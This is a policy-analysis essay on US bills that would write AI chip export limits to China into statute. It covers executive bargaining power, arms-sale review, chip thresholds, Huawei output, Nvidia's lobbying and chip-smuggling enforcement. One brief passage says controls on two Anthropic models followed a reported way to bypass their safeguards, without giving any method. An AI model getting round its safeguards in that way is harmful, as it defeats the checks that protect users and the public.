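In 2025, China got an American export control suspended by threatening a shortage of rare earths, which American manufacturers need for magnets and electronics. In late September, BIS extended the Entity List's restrictions to companies at least half owned by listed ones. Ten days later, China announced sweeping new controls on rare earths. After Trump met Xi Jinping at the end of October, each side suspended its measure for a year.

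A statute would make such threats less rewarding, because the President could not relax chip limits without Congress. The SAFE Chips Act, sponsored by Pete Ricketts, a Nebraska Republican, and Chris Coons, a Delaware Democrat, would have kept chip limits out of trade talks by freezing them for 30 months. A statute would also give American negotiators fewer options. In 2025 they got something they wanted by making concessions on export controls. Without that option, they would have had to offer something else or accept the shortage.

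The argument is much stronger for Blackwell chips than for the H200. Under every version of the AI Overwatch Act, the administration could eventually license H200 sales again, so Chinese negotiators could still ask for them. The bill also would not stop a president from trading away other controls, such as the Entity List.

### Predictability for companies and allies

Fixed limits should also help chip companies and allied governments plan years ahead. A chip takes several years to design, and Nvidia commits money to factories and suppliers long before it sells one. The $4.5 billion H20 charge shows how much a sudden rule change can cost. Japan and the Netherlands restricted exports of chipmaking equipment in 2023 under US pressure, at a cost to their own companies. They have less reason to do so again if Washington might lift its own limits a few months later.

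Most companies have opposed the bills, which suggests that they don't value this certainty highly. Roll Call reports that groups representing the major AI companies and their suppliers lobbied hard against the measures, with Anthropic the notable exception. Companies may prefer an unpredictable chance to sell over a predictable ban, which would be rational for a chipmaker. Still, their opposition makes the benefit to business a poor reason for the bills.

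The bills would create some uncertainty of their own. A freeze on H200 licenses that ends whenever the Commerce Department finishes a report is hard to plan around, and so is a ban that might lapse after 18 months. The argument about allies seems stronger the longer a ban lasts. A Dutch minister defending lost sales at home could make a better case by pointing to an American law that would be hard to repeal than by pointing to an agency rule.

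### Congress's power over foreign commerce

Congress has a stronger case than the opponents who say the bills intrude on the President's authority over foreign affairs, because the President's power to license chips comes from laws that Congress passed under its own power over foreign commerce. Khawam, a former State Department lawyer, counts four comprehensive statutes on dual-use exports since 1949, each of which set terms for how the executive could use its discretion.

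Courts generally recognize the least presidential power when a president acts against an express statute. This approach comes from a 1952 case in which the Supreme Court stopped President Truman from seizing steel mills during the Korean War. A president who licensed chips that Congress had banned would have to show that the Constitution gives him exclusive control over such sales, which would be difficult because they are plainly commercial.

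Congress has the authority to set the limits, but the bills' history gives some reason for caution about how well it would set them. Mast's bill, as the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Chairman Mast Introduces AI OVERWATCH Act to Secure America's Technological Dominance* described it, named "the Maduro regime of Venezuela" among the adversaries. US forces captured Nicolás Maduro two weeks after Mast introduced the bill, and the June 2026 text leaves Venezuela out. If the first version had become law at once, Congress would have had to amend it to remove Venezuela.

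### The comparison with arms sales

Mast introduced his bill in December 2025, eleven days after Trump approved H200 sales. Bloomberg Government's *Congress Revisits Export Curbs After Trump's H200 Approval* (2025) describes the oversight it called for as "arms-sale style." Since 1976, the Arms Export Control Act has required the executive to notify Congress of major weapons sales, usually 30 days before approving them. FDD Action (2026), an advocacy group that favors a hard line on China, argues that advanced chips should go through the same process.

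The comparison with arms sales rests on what a buyer can do with the chips. A large cluster can help design weapons, analyze intelligence or find weaknesses in computer networks, and a civilian owner can rent it to the military. Khawam notes that the Defense Department lists Tencent, one of the likeliest buyers, as a "Chinese Military Company". But most AI chips do civilian work, unlike missiles. Arms customers are also usually friendly governments with defense ties to the United States, while the chip bills concern sales to companies in rival states. This second difference favors more scrutiny for chips, since the United States has less influence over what happens after delivery.

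Notification would have some value even if Congress never blocked a sale. Licensing decisions are now largely confidential, and members of Congress have to ask for the records. In July 2026 Warren used a statutory power to demand information on how the administration had enforced the chip controls, according to the Senate Banking Committee's *Warren Invokes Power Under Statute* (2026). With advance notice, lawmakers could question an official about a specific buyer before the chips left the country.

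### Why Congress has never blocked an arms sale

Mast's bill would let Congress block a chip license through a joint resolution of disapproval. Like an ordinary bill, a joint resolution has to pass both chambers, and the President can veto it. A president who has just proposed a sale will normally veto a resolution against it, so opponents need two-thirds of each chamber to override the veto. If everyone votes, either 34 senators or 146 representatives are enough to sustain it.

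Congress cannot give itself an easier way to overturn an executive decision than passing a law, because of the Supreme Court's 1983 ruling in *INS v. Chadha*. The immigration service had suspended the deportation of Jagdish Chadha, a student who had overstayed his visa. Immigration law at the time let either chamber of Congress cancel such a suspension by itself, and the House did so. The Court ruled this unconstitutional because canceling the suspension changed Chadha's legal rights. That made it a legislative act, which must pass both chambers and go to the President.

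The arms sales law had a similar defect. It originally let the two chambers stop a sale without the President. Congress replaced that power with the joint resolution in 1986. Within months, both chambers voted to stop a sale of missiles to Saudi Arabia, and President Reagan vetoed the resolution. The Senate fell one vote short of overriding him, 66 to 34, after he had dropped the portable Stinger missiles from the package.

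In May 2019 the Trump administration declared an emergency over Iran, which let it skip the review period for 22 sales to Saudi Arabia, the United Arab Emirates and Jordan, worth about $8 billion. Congress passed three resolutions against the sales. Trump vetoed all three in July, and no override attempt won more than 46 votes in the Senate. According to Khawam, members have introduced about 300 resolutions of disapproval under the arms law, and none has blocked a sale.

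This record understates Congress's influence because most of the bargaining happens earlier. The State Department usually tells the committees about a planned sale 20 to 40 days before it sends formal notice. A committee's chair or senior minority member can then place a "hold", and the department generally waits until the objection is settled. Congress can also change a sale it fails to block, as Reagan's decision to drop the Stingers shows.

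But holds have no legal force. In February 2025 the administration went ahead with $8 billion in arms sales to Israel despite a hold. Khawam doubts that a similar custom would develop for chips, since the bill exists to restrain an administration that opposes its purpose. That seems right for the near future, because an administration that wanted to sell H200s would gain little by giving opponents an extra month to organize.

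Mast's June text would make it even harder for Congress to block a chip export than an arms sale. Congress would have to enact a resolution within 30 days of receiving the certification. The President may take ten days, not counting Sundays, to decide whether to veto it. That leaves both chambers less than three weeks to pass the resolution and then override a veto. The arms law speeds resolutions through the Senate, where a minority can otherwise delay most measures, but Mast's amendment has no such procedure. Read literally, the amendment would keep the 30-day deadline even in summer, when the notice period is longer, so Congress could lose much of that time to the recess.

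The U.S. Senate bill leaves out the resolution, and Banks's summary of the negotiated version lists certifications to Congress but no power to block a license. Congress can pass a law against a sale whether or not an earlier law provides for it, so Mast's provision would add little to the notice and the waiting period.

Raja Krishnamoorthi, an Illinois Democrat, introduced the No Advanced Chips for the CCP Act in August 2025. The bill offers a constitutional way around the veto problem because it would require Congress to approve any shipment, so a president who wanted to sell would have to win the votes. The summary on congress.wiki lists narrow exceptions, such as those for humanitarian uses and US embassies.

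### How firmly a ban would hold

A flat ban shifts the burden in the same way. While it lasts, Congress need not act to stop a Blackwell sale, and a president who wants one must persuade both chambers to change the law. That normally takes 60 votes in the Senate, so 41 senators could keep the ban in place. Opponents of an H200 license would need 67 Senate votes to stop it over a veto.

A ban's strength depends heavily on whether it includes a waiver. After the Chinese government killed protesters around Tiananmen Square in 1989, Congress suspended exports of American satellites for launch on Chinese rockets but let the President waive the suspension in the national interest, which Presidents George H. W. Bush and Clinton did repeatedly. The arms sales law bans weapons exports to state sponsors of terrorism and allows a waiver only if the President finds the sale "essential" to national security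 and notifies Congress.

The June 2026 House text has no waiver for the most powerful chips. Khawam defends the omission because it is hard to think of an emergency that would require sending advanced AI chips to China, Russia or Iran. He is less sure that Congress should impose a flat ban at all. A ban can outlast the reasons for it because Congress is slow to repeal laws, and he sees a strong argument for reviewing sales of top chips individually, as with arms sales.

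The 1999 satellite law shows how long it can take to loosen a limit set in statute. American manufacturers complained for years that the stricter licensing helped foreign competitors take their customers, but Congress did not give the President back the power to loosen the rules until January 2013. People who want a durable limit on China could find this history encouraging, since the law held through three presidencies.

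The ban in the defense bill would probably not last nearly that long. As of 9 December 2026, Congress was on track to pass the bill within days, according to The Business Times' *New export controls put on fast track after Jensen Huang hearing* (2026). Unless extended, an 18-month ban would expire about seven months before Trump's term ends in January 2029. Khawam expected the 24-month lock on thresholds in the earlier House bill to cover most of the rest of the term. The shorter ban therefore provides less of the protection that supporters wanted against this administration.

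The certification requirements for weaker chips may also have become less strict. The Senate bill would require proof that the buyer will never support China's military, even indirectly. According to Banks's summary of the negotiated version, as reported by WBIW, the Commerce Department would certify that a sale does not "violate existing end-user or use controls", undermine American supply or allow unauthorized remote access. If the final text matches that summary, officials would largely be certifying that a sale complies with rules that BIS can rewrite.

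Even a ban without a waiver depends on the executive branch to enforce it. In 2024 Congress required TikTok's Chinese owner to sell the app or lose access to the American market, and the Supreme Court upheld the law. Trump then ordered the Justice Department not to enforce it and extended that order several times while he negotiated a sale. A president could try something similar with chips by having BIS issue licenses that the statute forbids. Courts might never review those licenses, because export licensing is exempt from most of the usual challenges. Nvidia would still have to decide whether to ship under a license that contradicts the law, knowing that the next administration might treat the sale as a violation.

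## The case for leaving chip limits to the executive

The White House, Nvidia and most of the chip industry have defended chip sales more vigorously than the executive's right to decide on them. When President Trump presented his AI plan in July 2025, he promised to keep necessary protections but said "the greatest threat of all is to forfeit the race" and push America's partners toward a rival's technology. David Sacks proposed judging every export limit by whether it would help American technology "dominate the world". The trade lawyer Thomas Howell quotes both men in *The GAIN AI Act Will Undermine the Global Competitiveness*, published in late 2025 by the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank.

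Some of the opponents' arguments concern who should decide: technology changes faster than statutes, agencies can act on secret intelligence, and a president needs something to trade. Their arguments about lost revenue and Chinese dependence concern whether to sell at all. Those arguments apply equally to a strict BIS rule and a strict statute, so they support discretion only if officials will use it to allow sales.

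### Thresholds that age

The chip bills set fixed numerical limits, but chips improve quickly. Nvidia's A100, its best data center chip in 2020, has a total processing performance of 4,992. The B200, which Nvidia announced less than four years later, scores 36,000. At that pace, the best score doubles about every 16 months and would nearly triple during the 24 months that the Senate bill locks its thresholds.

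As chips improve, a fixed limit gets stricter relative to the best ones, whether or not anyone still considers the older ones dangerous. It can also become too loose if engineers find ways to make a chip more useful without raising its score, as Nvidia did after the 2022 rule. Officials who can rewrite a rule can correct both problems.

The bills deal with the second problem by letting BIS restrict more than the statute does. The first problem is serious for the Senate bill because it sets stricter limits on new chips. It could keep a data center chip designed in 2028 out of China for being as powerful as the A100.

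This objection is much weaker against the 18-month ban. By the time the ban expired, Blackwell would be about two generations behind on Nvidia's published schedule. At worst, a president would have to wait some months to sell a chip that was going out of date.

### Acting on intelligence

The 18-day controls on Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are the best recent example of the executive acting quickly. According to the American Action Forum, the administration acted partly because of a reported way to bypass the models' safeguards.

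Congress could not have imposed controls and lifted them in that time. The AI Overwatch Act took almost a year to go from introduction to the negotiated defense bill. If a statute without a waiver had restricted the two models, Anthropic would have needed another act of Congress to restore access, even after fixing the problem.

The same episode shows why people distrust executive discretion. The negotiations were private, so outsiders have little basis for judging whether the controls ended because the danger had passed or because Anthropic had agreed to something else. Senator Gillibrand's complaint about opaque standards applies equally to justified and unjustified controls.

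It is also an imperfect guide to chips. A developer can repair a model's safeguards in days, and can cut off access again if it runs the model on its own servers. But once Nvidia has delivered a chip, the buyer can use it for years. The power to reverse decisions quickly is less useful when the most serious mistake, approving a sale that should have been blocked, is hard to undo. The chip bills would also still let the executive impose new controls overnight.

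Speed depends on officials wanting to act. *Lutnick stalled curbing Nvidia chip sales to China* (Caputo and Curi, 2026) reports, based on six high-level sources, that in May, August and November 2026 Trump approved action against companies suspected of diverting Nvidia chips. The sources said Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick held it up each time. A department spokesperson denied that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had confronted Lutnick over the delay, and did not immediately comment on the other allegations.

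The Commerce Department issued its rule closing a chip loophole on 16 November, six months after Trump first approved it and five days after this story appeared. A ban on Blackwell sales would not have settled the dispute sooner, because the dispute was about which companies to act against, and the AI Overwatch Act would leave that decision to BIS. The delay is good evidence that flexible powers can go unused, but weaker evidence that the Act would help.

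### What a president can trade

China refines most of the world's rare earths and makes most of the magnets that use them, and American manufacturers cannot replace that supply in a year or two. If Beijing cuts it off, a president needs to offer something quickly. Relaxing a chip limit costs the Treasury nothing, requires no vote and can be done in small steps. Someone who takes this view can defend the July 2025 exchange of H20 sales for magnets as a good bargain, because Nvidia had deliberately weakened the H20.

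Lutnick made a defensive version of the argument in November 2026, when he warned Trump that new controls on diversion "will start a trade war with China", according to Caputo and Curi. The other officials in the room answered that China was already doing what he feared.

A ban on Blackwell sales would take away only part of this bargaining power, since the President could still bargain with tariffs and other export controls. The economist Thomas Schelling argued in 1960 that negotiators sometimes do better when the other side can see that they are unable to make concessions. If Chinese officials know that only Congress can release Blackwell chips, they have less reason to hold out for them. But the officials may also offer less if they want those chips most.

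After meeting Xi Jinping in the fall of 2025, Trump said he would keep the most advanced chips for the United States. If he meant it, the ban would rule out only a concession he never planned to make. Otherwise, the ban's supporters have good reason to worry that the chips could become part of a deal.

### Lost sales and research budgets

Designing a chip is expensive, and the money is spent before any are sold, so companies pay for the next design with profits from the current one. CSIS argues that restrictions slow American innovation by cutting chipmakers off from foreign revenue, capital and partners. Restrictions also make engineers spend time on weaker products for export, which Howell calls "innovation in reverse".

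This argument had some force in early 2025. In the fiscal year that ended that January, Nvidia made about $17 billion in China, or 13 percent of its revenue, and spent about $13 billion on research and development. Huang later estimated that the Chinese market could be worth $50 billion a year.

Nvidia has since grown so much that losing Chinese sales probably would not force it to cancel research projects. In November 2026, Xinhua's "Nvidia's Q3 revenue surges 103 pct as AI demand drives growth" reported quarterly revenue of $115.8 billion and net income of $65.3 billion. One quarter's profit is about five times what Nvidia spent on research in that whole fiscal year. China now supplies about 2 percent of Nvidia's revenue, and a $50 billion Chinese market would add around 11 percent to revenue at the current annual rate.

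The cost of a ban also depends on whether Nvidia has other buyers for the same chips. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, said in July 2025 that there was no shortage. If he is right, Nvidia cannot replace lost Chinese sales. If chips are scarce, Nvidia can sell them to someone else and the ban costs it little, but sales to China would leave American customers waiting. The industry claims that Chinese sales take nothing from Americans and that losing them would hurt badly. Both claims can be true only if chips are plentiful.

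The revenue argument is stronger for companies that make chipmaking machines. American firms contribute 41 percent of the value added in that market, according to American Action Forum. China supplied roughly 30 percent of Applied Materials' revenue in fiscal 2025 and about a third of Lam Research's. Howell's other concern, "designing out", also applies to these companies. Foreign suppliers may remove American parts from their products so that US rules no longer reach them. The MATCH Act would give them a new reason to, though it would also stop foreign rivals from taking some of the Chinese orders that American companies have already had to give up.

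### Keeping Chinese developers on American chips

Nvidia's lead rests partly on CUDA, the software programmers use to run their work on its chips. Engineers have been writing code for it for nearly two decades, and moving a large project to another company's chips can take months. If Chinese developers keep using CUDA, Huawei, the Chinese maker of the rival Ascend chips, has fewer customers and less help finding faults in its own software. Washington could also still threaten to cut off those developers' access to Nvidia's technology.

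Huang has made this argument for years. Caputo and Curi write that he largely convinced Trump and Lutnick that selling China less powerful chips keeps it dependent and stops it from developing alternatives. The day before his Senate hearing in December 2026, he still warned that restrictions could help Huawei build a protected market, according to EconoTimes' *NVIDIA’s Huang Defends Permitted China Chip Sales as Lawmakers Scrutinize Export Controls*. Sacks worries that in five years much of the developing world could be running on Huawei's computers and models from DeepSeek, a leading Chinese developer.

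Critics reply that dependence is useful only if the United States is prepared to cut off supply, and that China benefits from the chips in the meantime. Elizabeth Warren told the hearing that she had not met a single American who wanted the Chinese military to use American AI technology against the United States (Hendrix, 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*). When she asked about the military risks Nvidia had described in its license applications, Huang said the company had argued that China's military was unlikely to depend on American technology (Mollman, 2026, *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*).

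That answer is hard to reconcile with the case for selling. If the Chinese military avoids American chips because Washington could cut them off, the Chinese government can see the same danger for its banks, cloud companies and AI labs. Nvidia's argument works only if Beijing is cautious about military purchases and relaxed about nearly all others.

Chip companies can also depend on China, and Beijing can threaten those with a large business there. PBS News' *Nvidia and China agreed to ‘non-public’ conditions for key technology, testimony shows* (2026) describes testimony by Nvidia's top lawyer that the company accepted "non-public" conditions from Chinese regulators to win their approval for a key deal.

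### How good Chinese chips are, and how many there are

The dependence argument assumes that American limits speed up Chinese substitutes. The limits did give Huawei customers. Huang said in October 2025 that Nvidia's share of China's market for advanced AI chips had fallen from 95 percent to zero. But China was already trying to replace foreign chips before BIS issued its broad limits in 2022. It set up a national chip investment fund in 2014, and Huawei released its first Ascend 910 in 2019.

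Huawei's chips have improved since then but remain well behind Nvidia's best. The scores below use BIS's formula, with Huawei's announced specifications for the 950PR.

| Chip | Maker | Year | Total processing performance | Memory bandwidth (gigabytes per second) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| H20 | Nvidia | 2024 | 2,368 | 4,000 |
| Ascend 950PR | Huawei | 2026 | 8,000 | 1,600 |
| Ascend 910C | Huawei | 2025 | about 12,000 | 3,200 |
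| H200 | Nvidia | 2024 | 15,832 | 4,800 |
| B200 | Nvidia | 2024 | 36,000 | 8,000 |

Huawei's 2026 chip scores lower than its 2025 chip. The newer chip is more useful than its score suggests because it handles the short number formats that developers now favor for running models. But a company that was closing the gap with Nvidia would not normally release a successor with less raw power.

The shortage of chips is the bigger constraint. Bloomberg reported in September 2025 that Huawei planned to make about 600,000 of its 910C chips in 2026, roughly twice as many as in 2025. Each has about three-quarters of an H200's processing power, so together they would equal about 450,000 H200s, which matches the estimate of Chinese output that Khawam used. Chris McGuire, the former National Security Council official, estimated for the Council on Foreign Relations in December 2025 that Huawei would produce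 about 4 percent as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026 and 2 percent in 2027. McGuire favors tight controls, and these figures are forecasts, but later evidence also suggests a shortage.

"What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap", published by the research group Epoch AI in November 2026, compares Huawei's site in Inner Mongolia, one of China's largest data centers, with SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the world's largest. Huawei's site has about 7 percent of the computing capacity of Colossus 2. Epoch AI attributes the gap to Huawei's much smaller chip output and to the lower energy efficiency of its best chips. China has plenty of electricity, so inefficient chips are less of a problem for it than a shortage of chips.

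More demand would do little to increase China's output of AI chips, because Chinese factories already have more orders than they can fill. They lack extreme ultraviolet lithography machines and have trouble getting enough fast memory. Chip limits increase demand for Chinese substitutes, while equipment limits hold down the supply. So far the second effect seems much larger. This could change if China learns to make its own machines. Reuters reported in December 2025 that a Chinese team had built a prototype that generates extreme ultraviolet light but had not yet made working chips with it.

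The opponents' best evidence concerns software. DeepSeek reportedly tried to train a model on Huawei chips in 2025, ran into persistent technical problems and went back to Nvidia. By December 2026 it said that Huawei's Ascend 950 chips were handling substantial live traffic for its V4.1 Flash model, according to TechNode's "DeepSeek opens production inference code for Huawei Ascend chips". Running a finished model is easier than training one, because a fault on one chip need not ruin weeks of work on thousands of others. But DeepSeek also published its inference code for the Huawei chips, which makes it easier for other companies to leave Nvidia, much as Huang predicted.

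By Khawam's estimate, Chinese companies that bought every H200 allowed under the January 2026 rule would have had three times the new computing power that Chinese factories alone could supply that year. Sales on that scale would be justified only if they slowed Huawei down a great deal.

The American Action Forum compares today's controls with US and allied controls on the Soviet bloc, which delayed the spread of technology without preventing it. It seems reasonable to expect the same of chip controls. Writing the existing ban on Blackwell sales into law would add little to China's immediate need for substitutes, but it would give Chinese buyers more reason to expect the restriction to last.

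### Beijing's limits on buying Nvidia chips

The Chinese government has undermined the dependence strategy. In July 2025, Lutnick said on television that the United States wanted to sell China enough to get its developers "addicted" to American technology. The Financial Times later reported that senior Chinese officials found the remarks insulting and that regulators then moved to discourage purchases of the H20.

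China's internet regulator then summoned Nvidia to explain alleged security risks in the H20, which the company denied. In September 2025, the regulator told large technology firms to stop buying another chip that Nvidia had made for China. In November, Reuters reported that Beijing had ordered state-funded data centers to use Chinese AI chips and to remove foreign ones from early-stage projects. Beijing's reluctance over the H200 continued this policy.

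Opponents of controls can argue that Washington caused this by showing, from 2022 on, that it might cut off supply at any time. They may well be right, since Beijing grew more cautious after the controls began. But if they are, allowing sales again does not restore the old dependence, because Beijing has learned to avoid it. Chinese officials can let in as many chips as their labs need and keep the rest of the market for Huawei.

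Beijing still denounced the three American chip bills in July 2026 as a threat to global supply chains (Chow (2026), in *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*). Its objection is consistent with its own limits on chip purchases. China would lose little from a ban on chips it already cannot legally get, but the MATCH Act could deprive its factories of machines they use to make substitutes.

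### How Nvidia's position changed

In 2025 the Semiconductor Industry Association, the main trade group for American chipmakers, asked House and Senate leaders to remove Jim Banks's export provision from the Senate defense bill, according to Punchbowl News' *Chip industry fights ‘America First’ export control proposal*. Nvidia led the successful effort against the GAIN AI Act and said it never deprived American customers to serve the rest of the world.

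The campaign continued through most of 2026. In March, the association called the chip tracking required by the Chip Security Act "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Bill Foster, an Illinois Democrat who cosponsors the bill, said Nvidia's representatives had privately told him, "yeah, of course we can do this" (Newsroom America, *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip-Tracking Mandates Are Feasible, MIT Technology Review Reports*, 2026). Foster said they never put it in writing, and Nvidia did not respond to questions about his account. In September, Nvidia and AMD were lobbying the administration to remove or soften the chip provisions (Mills, *China Chip Export Controls Targeted by Nvidia and AMD*, 2026). As late as 17 November, *Congress Should Pass a Clean NDAA* (2026), by former Kansas congressman Todd Tiahrt, called for a defense bill without those provisions.

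By then the scandal over Huang's relationship with the former Megaspeed executive had weakened Nvidia's position. *Statement of Jensen Huang* (Huang 2026), his written testimony of 3 December, neither supported nor opposed any bill. He wrote that "the U.S. government sets policy" and that Nvidia's job was to comply. He still held that the world's AI should run on American technology, but added that Americans should get the most advanced chips first, and more of them than any other country. The GAIN AI Act, which Nvidia had spent the previous year trying to defeat, was meant to put American buyers first.

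Huang also changed his account of whether chips were being smuggled. In May 2025 he said there was "no evidence of any AI chip diversion" (*The question Nvidia was built not to ask*, 2026), but at the hearing he said he believed smuggling was happening. Three days before he testified, Nvidia began requiring non-American neoclouds, companies that rent out AI chips, to use its Fleet Intelligence software to prove where their chips are, according to *Nvidia export compliance push aims to ‘protect American technology’* (Stanciuc, 2026). Nvidia had introduced the software a year earlier to help customers monitor their own chips.

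## How chip limits are enforced and how much gets through

A limit on chip sales, whether Congress or BIS sets it, does little if smugglers can get the chips to China or a Chinese lab can rent them in Malaysia. BIS has few inspectors abroad, so it relies heavily on chipmakers and sellers to check where the chips go.

### What exporters must check

An exporter has to work out whether a sale needs a license, which depends on the chip's specifications, the destination, the buyer and the intended use. It checks everyone involved against government lists such as the Entity List and looks for signs that the stated buyer is a front. In May 2025 BIS published warning signs for AI chips, including a customer that never bought such chips before the October 2022 limits and a data center that cannot show it has enough power to run the chips.

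Under the regulations, an exporter "knows" that chips are going to a forbidden destination if it is aware of a high probability that they are. A court can infer that awareness if the exporter deliberately avoided asking.

This standard works best when the exporter deals directly with the user, but AI chip designers often don't. Jacob Feldgoise of CSET, a Georgetown research center, told Tavenner (2026, *Should We Track AI Chips?*) that a chip might pass through a server manufacturer, a distributor and a reseller before it reaches the user, and that each sale gives smugglers an opportunity. Most of the chips are also made outside the United States, so American officers have little chance to stop them in transit.

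### How BIS finds violations

BIS looks for signs of diversion in trade and licensing records, intelligence reports, tips from industry and companies' own admissions. It also carries out "end-use checks", in which an official visits a foreign buyer to confirm that the goods are where they should be. About a dozen export control officers posted abroad do much of this work, and they cover every kind of controlled product. In early 2025 a single officer covered all of Southeast Asia, the main smuggling route for AI chips.

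In China, officers need the government's cooperation to make a visit. Since October 2022, BIS's policy has been to penalize a buyer if its government blocks a check for 60 days, and it can put the buyer on the Entity List after another 60. American investigators have also secretly put trackers in selected shipments that they thought might be diverted, according to *U.S. embeds location tracking devices in AI chip shipments*, a Reuters story in Harapan Daily.

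BIS had fewer than 600 employees in 2025 and a budget of $191 million, which Congress raised to about $235 million for fiscal year 2026. That money pays for licensing and rulemaking as well as enforcement.

### What violators face

People who willfully violate the rules face up to 20 years in prison and a $1 million fine. BIS can impose civil penalties without proving intent, up to about $374,000 per violation or twice the value of the transaction, whichever is greater. BIS can also bar a violator from dealing in American exports, which could ruin a company that depends on them.

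For a large sale, the civil penalty can be much bigger than the criminal fine. In February 2026 Applied Materials, an American maker of chipmaking equipment, agreed to pay about $252 million over shipments to SMIC, China's largest chipmaker. That was twice the value of the shipments.

Penalties of this size should deter an established company with assets in the United States. They are less of a threat to a smuggler who can close a shell company and disappear. If a smuggler makes a $50 million profit on chips worth $100 million, a $200 million fine outweighs that profit only if the chance of having to pay it is above one in four.

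### The Houston case

Alan Hao Hsu, who ran a Texas company called Hao Global, pleaded guilty in October 2025 to smuggling Nvidia chips. Between October 2024 and May 2025, he and others exported or tried to export at least $160 million worth of H100s and H200s. Hsu used false paperwork to hide what the goods were and where they were going. More than $50 million in payments came from China.

Prosecutors also charged Fanyue Gong and Benlin Yuan. According to the prosecutors, workers at American warehouses replaced Nvidia's labels with those of an invented company, "SANDKYAN". Shipping papers described the chips as adapters. Yuan allegedly helped find inspectors to check the relabeled goods and told them not to mention China. Investigators seized more than $50 million in chips and cash.

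The Justice Department announced the case on 8 December 2025, the day President Trump said Nvidia could sell H200s to approved Chinese customers. The government was prosecuting people for selling China a chip it had just decided to license. This is legally consistent, because licensed sellers must accept conditions on buyers and quantities, but the timing made it harder to argue that the chip itself was too dangerous to sell.

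A much larger case followed in March 2026. Reuters' *US lawmakers ask whether Nvidia CEO's smuggling remarks misled regulators* (2026) reported charges against three men tied to Super Micro, a server maker that buys Nvidia's chips, including co-founder Yih-Shyan "Wally" Liaw. 3DTested's *US senators want to suspend Nvidia AI chip export licenses to China*, citing the Financial Times, values the hardware at $2.5 billion, more than ten times BIS's annual budget. Prosecutors alleged that the men sent servers to China through a company in Southeast Asia and set out non-working replicas for inspectors. If that is true, an inspector who only counts machines can miss a very large diversion.

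### How many chips smugglers have moved

Tavenner cites an estimate that smugglers took more than 450,000 advanced AI chips into China in 2024 and 2025, enough for one or two of the largest AI supercomputers as of early 2026. That is comparable to Huawei's planned output for 2026. Even if the estimate is twice the real number, smuggling has been a major source of computing power for China.

Indictments and press investigations have revealed more than ten chip-smuggling schemes, which together give a minimum for how much is smuggled. Epoch AI and the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, have used statistical models to estimate the total.

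Undetected smuggling is hard to estimate. Feldgoise says it matters a great deal whether the hidden share is 50 percent or 90 percent. If investigators had found 100,000 smuggled chips, the total would be 200,000 at 50 percent and a million at 90 percent. The known cases may also be unrepresentative. Hsu's group used American warehouses and bank accounts, which made it easier to catch than a group that works entirely in Southeast Asia.

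Earlier estimates had very wide ranges. CNAS (2023) simulated a concerted smuggling effort before there was much evidence of one, and got results ranging from hundreds to hundreds of thousands of chips a year. The top of that range was about 4 percent of the AI chips the world would make in 2025. In June 2025, CNAS researchers estimated that smugglers had moved between 10,000 and several hundred thousand chips in 2024, with a median of 140,000.

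The Super Micro case allows a rough check of the 450,000 estimate. If a server with eight chips costs about $400,000, then $2.5 billion would buy about 50,000 chips, and nine schemes of that size would account for all 450,000. Most known schemes are much smaller, so the estimate can only be right if a lot of smuggling goes undetected, but it no longer looks far-fetched. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* cites a Financial Times investigation that found $1 billion of Nvidia chips had reached China in three months.

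### What Huang told the Senate

At the Senate hearing on 3 December 2026, Jensen Huang acknowledged chip smuggling and blamed a "very complicated" supply chain (The Straits Times, *Nvidia chief Jensen Huang acknowledges chip smuggling in bruising Senate grilling*, 2026). He maintained that Nvidia had complied with export controls.

According to NPR's *What we learned from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony* (2026), Huang testified that he learned in 2024 of a US government investigation into whether Megaspeed, a customer based in Singapore, was diverting chips to China. Nvidia later found out that Megaspeed did not want it to look into some of the chips in Megaspeed's data centers. Nvidia put Megaspeed on a "no-sell" list in June 2025. Megaspeed denies wrongdoing.

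By this account, Huang already knew about the investigation in May 2025, when he said there was "no evidence" of diversion. His statement was misleading, though it may have been narrowly defensible, since an investigation is not proof. Nvidia stopped selling to the company only a month later. The episode is a good reason not to rely on a seller's assurances about its own customers.

Senators Warren and Banks had already asked the Commerce Department in March whether Huang's denials had influenced its licensing decisions. According to 3DTested, they also wanted the department to reconsider licenses for advanced Nvidia chips going to China and to intermediaries in Malaysia, Thailand, Vietnam and Singapore.

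### The Chip Security Act

The Chip Security Act is meant to give BIS better evidence. It would require companies to have a way to verify that advanced chips they send abroad have not been diverted. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it 42 to 0, according to The Lobby News' *Chip Security Act* (2025).

Warren described the aim simply: any chip that leaves the country "should be tagged", as Faisal reports. The text that Bill Huizenga, a Michigan Republican, offered for the defense bill in June 2026 is less strict. In that version, which the House Rules Committee published, the Commerce Department could accept any of several methods:

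- regular audits or inventories at the buyer's site
- regular statements from an American company, or another that the department trusts, that it can account for all its chips
- location checks based on signal timing
- anything else that shows "with significant confidence" that a chip has not gone to a forbidden country

The department could set different requirements for different regions and companies. For example, it might accept statements from a large American cloud company but require location checks from a new reseller in Malaysia. Faisal similarly describes the version in the December negotiations as a choice between location tracking and inventory monitoring.

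The June text would have the Commerce Department report to Congress on possible methods within 210 days, propose rules within 270 days and finalize them within a year. If the President signed the bill in December 2026, companies might not have to comply until December 2027. An 18-month ban on Blackwell sales would expire about six months later, so tracking would be in place for only its last third.

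The requirement would apply when a chip is exported or changes hands abroad. It would do nothing about smuggled chips already running in China.

### Estimating location from signal delay

Satellite positioning is a poor way to track AI chips because the signals often cannot get through data center walls, and smugglers can fake them. Most of the interest is therefore in methods based on timing. A "landmark" server at a known location sends the chip a message and measures how long the chip takes to reply with a cryptographic signature that identifies it.

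A server can work out the maximum distance to a chip by timing the chip's reply to a message. Nothing travels faster than light, which covers about 300 kilometers in a millisecond. The message has to go there and back, so each millisecond of delay allows for at most 150 kilometers of distance. If a server in Singapore gets a reply in two milliseconds, the chip is within 300 kilometers. Shenzhen is about 2,600 kilometers from Singapore, so a chip there could not reply in less than about 17 milliseconds. In practice the delay would be longer, because signals in optical fiber travel at about two-thirds the speed of light and rarely take a straight path.

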